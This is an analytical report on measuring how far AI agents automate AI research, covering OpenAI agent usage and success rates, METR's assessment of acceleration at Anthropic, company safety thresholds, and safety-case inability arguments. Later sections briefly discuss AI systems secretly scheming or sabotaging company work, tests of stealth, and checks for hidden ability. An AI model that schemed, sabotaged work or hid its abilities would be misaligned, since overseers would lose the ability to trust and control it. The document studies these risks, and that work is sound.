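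OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.) Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less total time than people worked. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spent a week on a hopeless idea would raise them as much as one that spent the week finding a better optimizer. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

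OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI that range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. This fits the results of the open-ended tests, in which agents were better at engineering than at choosing experiments. But the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a researcher can plan a month's work in one sentence.

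Some of the more persuasive evidence is informal. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main support channels. OpenAI chose which of this evidence to publish, but what researchers did when they had a problem to solve is harder to inflate than a count of agent hours.

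### Success rates on real tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed using the tasks its researchers asked them to do, rather than a list drawn up for the purpose. In the September analysis, another AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

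| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied more with the type of work than with its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with an 11-point drop from the shorter time band to the longer one. Both kinds of work are engineering, so a single success rate for engineering would hide the gap. Some of it could still come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

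An agent that failed to finish alone may still have been useful with some help. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports count tasks in the same way, the 35% that finished alone were less than half of all successes, and agents succeeded more than 70% of the time when successes with human help are included.

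The success rates could be quite different if the uncertain outcomes were known. Suppose the classifier examines 1,000 sessions, cannot determine the outcome of 300, and finds that agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, or 322 sessions. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The uncertain sessions are also unlikely to be a random selection. It is much easier to establish that a program now runs than that an agent correctly explained why a model was difficult to fine-tune, so the rates probably reflect work with a clear result more than other work.

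Changes in what researchers delegate make the trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If half of the delegated tasks are routine, the success rate is 50%. If researchers start trusting the agents with more unusual work and the routine share falls to a quarter, the rate drops to 35%, although the agents are as good as before. The rate can also rise without the agents improving, when researchers learn what agents cannot do and stop asking for it. OpenAI reports a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which would make the recorded improvement too small. But the time bands already correct for length, and tasks within a band could have become harder or easier.

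### Why the company figures are so far below the time horizons

METR's time horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on such horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Naam compares agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, in company data and on benchmarks. The company figures come from OpenAI's November data and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark figures come from METR's chart, which Naam extends to newer models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and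 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam instead uses the strongest model available on 1 September, with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which implies that the companies' agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, because two rates are enough to determine the two unknowns in METR's curve. The first two columns below use 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands. The last column uses METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples.

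| | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 40 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 8 hours |

The gap is eighteenfold in the top row and about thirtyfold in the bottom row. The bottom-row gap is close to Naam's 33, so the discrepancy does not come from using ECI to extend the chart.

The growth rates are much closer than the levels. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, and in the table it hardly grows from March to October either. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, a rate between METR's long-run figure and its latest one. The flat 80% horizon may be partly due to an artefact that METR found in its own data, where extra successes on long tasks lower the estimate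 for short ones. Here the curve must extend from tasks of about three hours to tasks a tenth as long. A direct count of successes on 15-minute tasks would be better evidence.

The levels in the comparison measure different things. METR tasks come with complete instructions and a scorer, whereas a colleague's request often leaves something out. If the researcher has to supply it later, the task no longer counts as a success in OpenAI's figure for unaided work. Naam similarly points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them right or wrong.

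The task times also aren't directly comparable, because METR's are for skilled outsiders, while an estimate for an OpenAI task may be for someone who works with the code every day. If the insider needs a quarter of the outsider's time, a task that counts as eight hours in METR's data would count as two in OpenAI's.

Real tasks may also be impossible. People have completed most of METR's tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong. Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be a fifth as long as it would be if every task were possible, and its 50% horizon would be two-thirds as long. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Naam's critics have also raised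 this objection.

A factor of four for the insider's speed and a factor of five for impossible tasks would together account for a factor of 20 in Naam's 33-fold gap. Nobody has measured either factor, so this shows only that ordinary differences in definition could produce most of the gap. The forecasts would still fail, because real research involves vague instructions, missing context and ideas that were never going to work. Whichever of these is the cause, anyone who takes a 40-hour horizon to mean that an agent can take over a week of a researcher's work will be wrong.

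Limits in what the models can do probably explain at least part of the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

Anthropic's figures look far better than OpenAI's. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Claude may have been that much better than OpenAI's agents, or the two companies may have defined tasks and success differently. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published enough detail to settle this.

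### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Success rates on single tasks do not show whether research as a whole is going faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

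METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

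When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the lower estimate more. Because it is unclear which is right, "about twice" is a fair central guess, but the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for that size.

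One further indicator agrees with it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in a private Anthropic report, and that Anthropic's own central estimate was just below two. These numbers share a source with the rest of the data, so they are weaker support than an outside measurement. They still count as some evidence because METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

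METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, removing AI's share of the increase would leave research going at 1.2 times the old rate. METR argues this partly by eliminating the obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic trained its models with more computing power. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though it thinks other factors probably did contribute to the acceleration in late 2025.

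Ruling out other explanations can miss causes that nobody thought to check, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Better evidence may exist that outsiders cannot see. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's statement that it saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were certain which was correct.

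METR's estimate describes a company of skilled people who use agents and choose the questions themselves, not what agents can do alone. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast even if the agents had no better judgement than those in the Princeton study. The improvement is also measured on well-specified tasks, so better research judgement might not raise the models' scores at all. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still thought the pace was high enough that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

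Activity at Anthropic has grown much more than progress has. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models' rate of improvement roughly doubled. The two comparisons start from different periods, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason not to treat lines of code, or OpenAI's agent hours, as a measure of research output.

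### Experiments with a fixed task

An experiment could measure AI's contribution more directly than a trend can. The natural design is to let some people use AI, forbid it to others, and compare how long they take. METR tried this with software developers and found that it was becoming unworkable. By February 2026, METR was probably missing data on the most active users of AI, mainly because developers expected AI to help so much that they were less willing to join a study that might forbid it (METR, 2026). Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged some as well. When they had agents, some participants chose different tasks that suited the agents' strengths.

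The last problem affects every measure of *uplift*, or how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. If a researcher's usual analysis took four hours and now takes two, the uplift on old tasks is two. With an agent, the researcher also builds an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken twenty by hand, so the uplift on that new task is twenty. But the researcher never thought the chart was worth twenty hours, so the value of the work has risen much less. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt this figure.

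In METR's November pilot, people randomly assigned Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those assigned Opus 4.6. The pilot avoids both problems because everyone optimised the same script, so nobody could switch to a more convenient task, and everyone had a model, so nobody had to work without AI. The design can also distinguish between models that RE-Bench no longer can, because the script's running time has no pass mark.

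A speed-up measured in hours can make a small difference look large. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 60% after 4.4 hours and by 62% after eight, because the easy improvements ran out. A newer model that gets them to 62% after 4.4 hours is 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, even though the final script is barely better. The measure is more useful when further work keeps producing improvements at a steady rate than when both groups soon reach a limit. It also doesn't cover tasks in which the researcher has to decide what to optimise.

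### Tracking automation directly

In March 2026, before any of these figures appeared, Chan and colleagues argued that benchmarks could not settle how far companies had automated their research. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the work of producing and ranking ideas, and a high score may not survive contact with a real workplace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a set of metrics that companies could track instead, or alongside:

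| What a company wants to know | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research | Evaluations on AI research tasks; randomised comparisons of people and AI; staff surveys |
| How automation affects oversight | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do; incidents in which AI systems subvert the company's work; reviews of how well past oversight worked |
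| How much of the research AI does | Number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour; how researchers spend their time |

Chan and colleagues intend readers to combine these metrics, because each has an innocent explanation on its own. A fall in the number of researchers, for example, could result from automation or a hiring freeze. But it would be concerning if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work.

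OpenAI has begun to publish something like three of these metrics. Its November report covers the cost of agents relative to human labour, how researchers allocate their time, and what they think of the agents. The harder metrics, such as reviews of past oversight, take more work and may expose more. For sensitive numbers, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. Officials could then see some of what a company would redact from a public assessment.

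The metric closest to research judgement is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. However, a company could let agents make more of these decisions either because the agents had become good at making them or because its staff were in a hurry. To find out which, the company could have an agent record, before the researchers choose, which experiment it would run next, and then compare both choices with what the experiments found. Only a company can collect such records on a large scale, because only a company has the unpublished questions, the agents and the results in one place.

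## How companies have used the scores in safety decisions

An *AI research threshold* is a level of AI research capability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all set such thresholds, and for a time much of the evidence that their models were below these thresholds came from scored tasks. By early 2026 many of Anthropic's tasks had become too easy for its models, so the company turned to staff surveys, capability trends and estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research.

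### What the thresholds describe

A threshold can concern AI that assists researchers, AI that replaces them, or the pace of progress, and meeting one doesn't imply meeting the others. Good assistants might double a company's pace of research even if no AI system could replace anyone there. A system that could replace a junior researcher might change the pace very little if computing power were the bottleneck.

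The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two. Anthropic has reworded its threshold more than once since its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The current wording comes from version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The last row of the table follows Cotra's paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

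| Policy | Threshold | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Assisting |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replacing, or pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace |
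| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Replacing |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (lower level) | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Replacing |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Models can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Replacing, or pace |
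| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Pace |

Anthropic also changed the consequences of crossing its threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the threshold has been part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress and called the edit minor.

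Scores on these tasks, such as the medal rate on Kaggle competitions, do not directly measure the pace of progress or how much a researcher gains from an assistant. A low score can support the claim that a model is below a threshold only if reaching the threshold requires the skill that the task tests.

### Scored tasks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, OpenAI's system cards (documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks) reported results from several scored tasks in the category of AI self-improvement. These included MLE-bench, PaperBench and a test in which the model has to reproduce a change that an employee once made to OpenAI's own code. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in this category.

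These tasks suit the High level better than most other thresholds. A research engineer mostly writes, runs and repairs code for someone else's idea, and a model that does this badly cannot be a very good engineering assistant. The test on OpenAI's own code also comes closest to the setting the threshold describes. But High is defined by the effect on researchers, and a model could raise their output considerably while failing many tasks on its own. In OpenAI's later figures, for example, people had helped with over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

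Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench in 2025 and concluded that the model had reached neither of the company's capability levels for machine-learning research. The automation level requires a model to do everything a research team does, and RE-Bench's seven engineering problems cover only a small part of that work. Failing them is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can't fully automate research, but passing them is only weak evidence that it can. Newer models pass nearly every time, so their results no longer provide evidence against full automation.

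### February 2026: Anthropic's cut-offs stop working

Anthropic built its own suites of research tasks. The first, described in its system cards, includes writing faster programs for graphics chips, forecasting a time series and speeding up the training of a small language model. Each task has a cut-off meant to represent between a few hours and a working week of expert effort. The second suite uses training exercises and scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on.

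Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First research suite | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second research suite | 0.613, against a cut-off of 0.6 |
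| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Trend in the abilities of successive models | Steady exponential progress, held with low confidence |

The cut-off of 0.6 was a "rule-out threshold". The suite's designer judged that a model scoring below it could not match an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Opus 4.6 scored just above it, so the suite could no longer be used to rule out that the model matched such a researcher, though the score does not prove that it did. The first suite, which was nearly saturated, had much the same problem.

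Anthropic nevertheless judged that its models "do not meet these capability thresholds". This was not a contradiction, because the new threshold was about large, top-tier teams and the cut-off was about a junior employee. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, but that this was far from automating all of the company's AI research. It also acknowledged that concrete evaluations were making this gap harder to demonstrate.

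The company rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low because the model's capabilities were limited. This inability claim depended mostly on the survey, since the research suites were nearly saturated.

### What sixteen employees can establish

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It deliberately included people who maintain infrastructure as well as researchers.

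METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The sample and the answer options could both have hidden reasons for concern. If 18% of the relevant staff had thought that the model could replace a junior colleague, a random group of 15 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. And if all 16 had put the chance of such a change within three months at 45%, they would all have answered "no", although a chance that high would be alarming.

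The employees' reasons are more informative than the count. They said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. They thought it had raw power but lacked taste and did not revise its plans well when it learned something new. The agents in the Princeton study, which used the later Opus 4.8, failed in a similar way when they stuck with weak projects after their own reviewer had rejected them.

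Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research. Beyond its criticism of the survey, METR objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, and that this could contribute to the same dangers. A survey about replacing one junior researcher provides little evidence about that possibility. However, the same employees estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

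METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original document alone. This is a problem for a safety process, because a company cannot base a release decision on evidence that appears afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the review came out.

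### August 2026: a harder test and a different question

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) introduced the updated threshold and covered models that existed by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a harder test that Anthropic had also built. It measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. On the rest, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

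CoBench uses real problems from inside a leading company, which makes it more relevant than a Kaggle competition. But as in other scored tasks, the model is given the question. CoBench tests diagnosis of the kind needed in Marin's search for the layer with runaway weights. The 85% figure is a judgement, like the earlier 0.6, and a model could reach it without being able to run a research programme.

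CoBench bears on whether a model can replace researchers, but the threshold now depends on whether progress has doubled. A model that diagnoses 63% of such problems is not good enough to replace researchers, but it could save them a lot of time. Mowshowitz notes that substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, which nobody in February's survey had thought. If those engineers are right, Anthropic's models were close to the threshold in its 2025 policy, which the company had since replaced.

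Anthropic judged the pace of progress mainly from trends. It had fitted a trend to its capability index after Mythos Preview appeared, and the estimated speedup depended heavily on when it was assumed to have begun. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the speedup began at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it began at Opus 4.6. The second estimate rests on very few models and one large jump.

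Anthropic did not count that jump towards its threshold because it believed AI had not caused the jump. The threshold requires both a doubling and a plausible link to AI, so a company can stay below it despite a high measured pace if it judges that AI was not the cause. That judgement is much harder for an outsider to check than a benchmark score.

The public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately estimated a factor of just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because, although the two statements are compatible, a reader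 of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did.

Later published estimates of the speed-up rose. Mowshowitz recounts that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 times, and that a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, the figure METR reported.

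### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Days later, METR published its assessment, with a central estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before. Cotra compared the assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was Cotra's personal view, formed without taking part in METR's assessment or seeing the redacted evidence.

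The two positions are close, and they differ partly because they cover different periods. Anthropic's August statement covered models up to mid-July, while METR's data ran to October. But METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already passed the threshold, so the dates don't fully explain the difference.

The threshold of two lies well inside the confidence interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's index, so these data cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the company must show that it has crossed the threshold or that it has not, which it can no longer do. The second standard fits the purpose of a safety threshold better, and Anthropic used its cut-off of 0.6 that way. The policy also applies when the company merely expects progress to double, and a company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold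 is close to expecting that.

The wording about causes can also be read in different ways. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, a doubling of the pace includes only a 1.8-fold speed-up from AI. For AI alone to double the pace, at the same 80% share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one. Cotra's paraphrase doesn't require this stricter test, because the acceleration need only be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

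Anthropic could also object that the policy concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at research judgement, the index overstates the general pace. This is a serious reason for doubt, but accepting it would also weaken Anthropic's argument in August, based on the same index, that progress had not yet doubled.

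Cotra's reading is reasonable but probably a little too confident. It is reasonable because the central estimates are near two, AI is the leading explanation, and the policy does not require certainty. But the public evidence alone would not settle the question even if everyone agreed on the wording, because METR could not publish most of what it found informative.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

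The threshold is about the pace of progress, while staff report their personal productivity in surveys. Cotra explains why the two numbers can differ several-fold.

AI capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods, which let a company get more from the same compute. Suppose each has contributed one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra arrives at the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

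Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to grow with the square of the desired speed-up. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that this speed-up now requires perhaps ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to that figure.

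In the February survey, the median employee reported twice the output. By the reverse calculation, methods would have improved 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two), and total progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast if methods and compute had contributed equally. A doubling of personal productivity was therefore compatible with Anthropic's view in February that progress was fairly steady.

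The result depends heavily on the weights. If labour counted for only a third, the labour required would rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra's ten and the staff's 12 may agree only by coincidence, since neither number is precise and people judge their own productivity badly. Kwa (2026), a METR staff member, estimated the same quantity from the eightfold growth in code at Anthropic. All the economic models Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. These calculations can show whether a claimed speed-up is consistent with other figures, but not whether the pace of progress has more than doubled.

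### What crossing would change

Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning. It is concerned about a period in which AI-driven research speeds up further AI research, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power within a year. Doubling the pace of progress would fall far short of that. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, while Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound quickly.

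Early warnings are useful only if companies act on them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems would automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have completed most of its listed safety goals by then. It met one goal early, when its automated system for attacking its safeguards against biological misuse matched or beat the best outside submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had also built prototypes of a more secure research environment.

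Anthropic has set later dates for other goals. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage or theft. It aims to make broad security improvements by 1 July 2027. If the threshold was crossed in October, some of the safeguards meant to accompany it were not yet in place.

Mowshowitz doubts that the safeguards would be enough even if they were ready on time, because better security does little about a concentration of power or about AI progress that outruns society's ability to respond. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to take its thresholds seriously but not literally. The company would probably find a way to change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would probably act if a model seemed dangerous without crossing one. Either response could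 be sensible in a particular case, but outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement instead of a rule fixed in advance.

Anthropic has begun to treat the pace of AI development as a risk in itself. In October it added a goal to publish, by 15 January 2027, policy options that would let governments influence that pace, or to explain why it decided not to.

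## What a weak score rules out and what it does not

A company that points to low scores as evidence that its model cannot automate AI research is relying on a short argument:

1. Any model that could do the research would pass this task.
2. This model fails the task.
3. Therefore this model cannot do the research.

The third statement follows from the first two. The first is that the task is *necessary* for the research, meaning that nothing could do the research without being able to do the task.

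Safety engineers would put this argument inside a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates three kinds of argument for AI with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant (an inability argument), is in jail (a control argument), or does not steal (a trustworthiness argument). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that AI developers had relied mainly on inability arguments. This may be because an inability argument does not also require evidence that the system is controlled or trustworthy.

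### When the argument holds

Showing that a task is necessary is often harder than showing that a model failed it. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that an AI system would need both stealth on a par with the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm while secretly pursuing its own aims. The model did poorly on tests of both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for severe harm that had required no stealth, and found cases where ordinary controls had failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

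A task is not necessary for AI research if people who cannot do it still do good research. Plenty of good researchers could not write a very fast program for a graphics chip, so failure on the RE-Bench problem that requires one rules out very little. Far fewer would be unable to get an ordinary experiment to run, so consistent failure across many ordinary engineering tasks is better evidence of inability to do research than failure on one difficult task.

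What a weak score rules out also depends on the pass mark. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model does not add to the risk of cyberattacks. They consider a test adequate only if a score below the pass mark implies that the risk is of no concern, and they recommend setting the mark by experiments with people. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, a choice that outside experts could check.

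The argument also requires that the score reflect the model's best performance. *Safety Cases* describes supervised fine-tuning as the best available check for hidden ability: people do the task, and developers train the model on records of their work, then test it again. The check can miss an ability if there are too few records or if the model would have succeeded by a different strategy. Both problems are likely in research. RE-Bench's entire human baseline is 71 attempts, and there is no standard record of how a good researcher decides which anomaly to pursue. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement.

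A model that cannot do the task may still reach the same result another way. Thousands of trials that each use little compute can make up for poor choices of experiment, and a colleague can supply the one step that an agent gets wrong. *Safety Cases* therefore requires the testers to be about as good at finding such routes as the people who will use the model. This is hard to achieve for AI research, because the users are the company's own researchers, who have strong reasons to work around the model's weaknesses and far outnumber any evaluation team.

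Finally, the result must hold for the model as the company uses it. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools. An evaluator might test one agent on one chip for a day. Inside a company, the same model may have access to internal code, records of past experiments and many other agents, and the company may train it further after the test.

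### How much a failure should change an estimate

Since these conditions are rarely certain, a failed test changes the probability that a model is capable but doesn't settle the question. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model can do some kind of research. An incapable model would fail the test 80% of the time, and a capable one would fail 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failure:

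P(capable | fails) = P(fails | capable) × P(capable) / P(fails)

= (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.65 = 1.5%

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. Of these, 10 capable models and 640 incapable ones would fail the test, so only 10 of the 650 models that failed would be capable.

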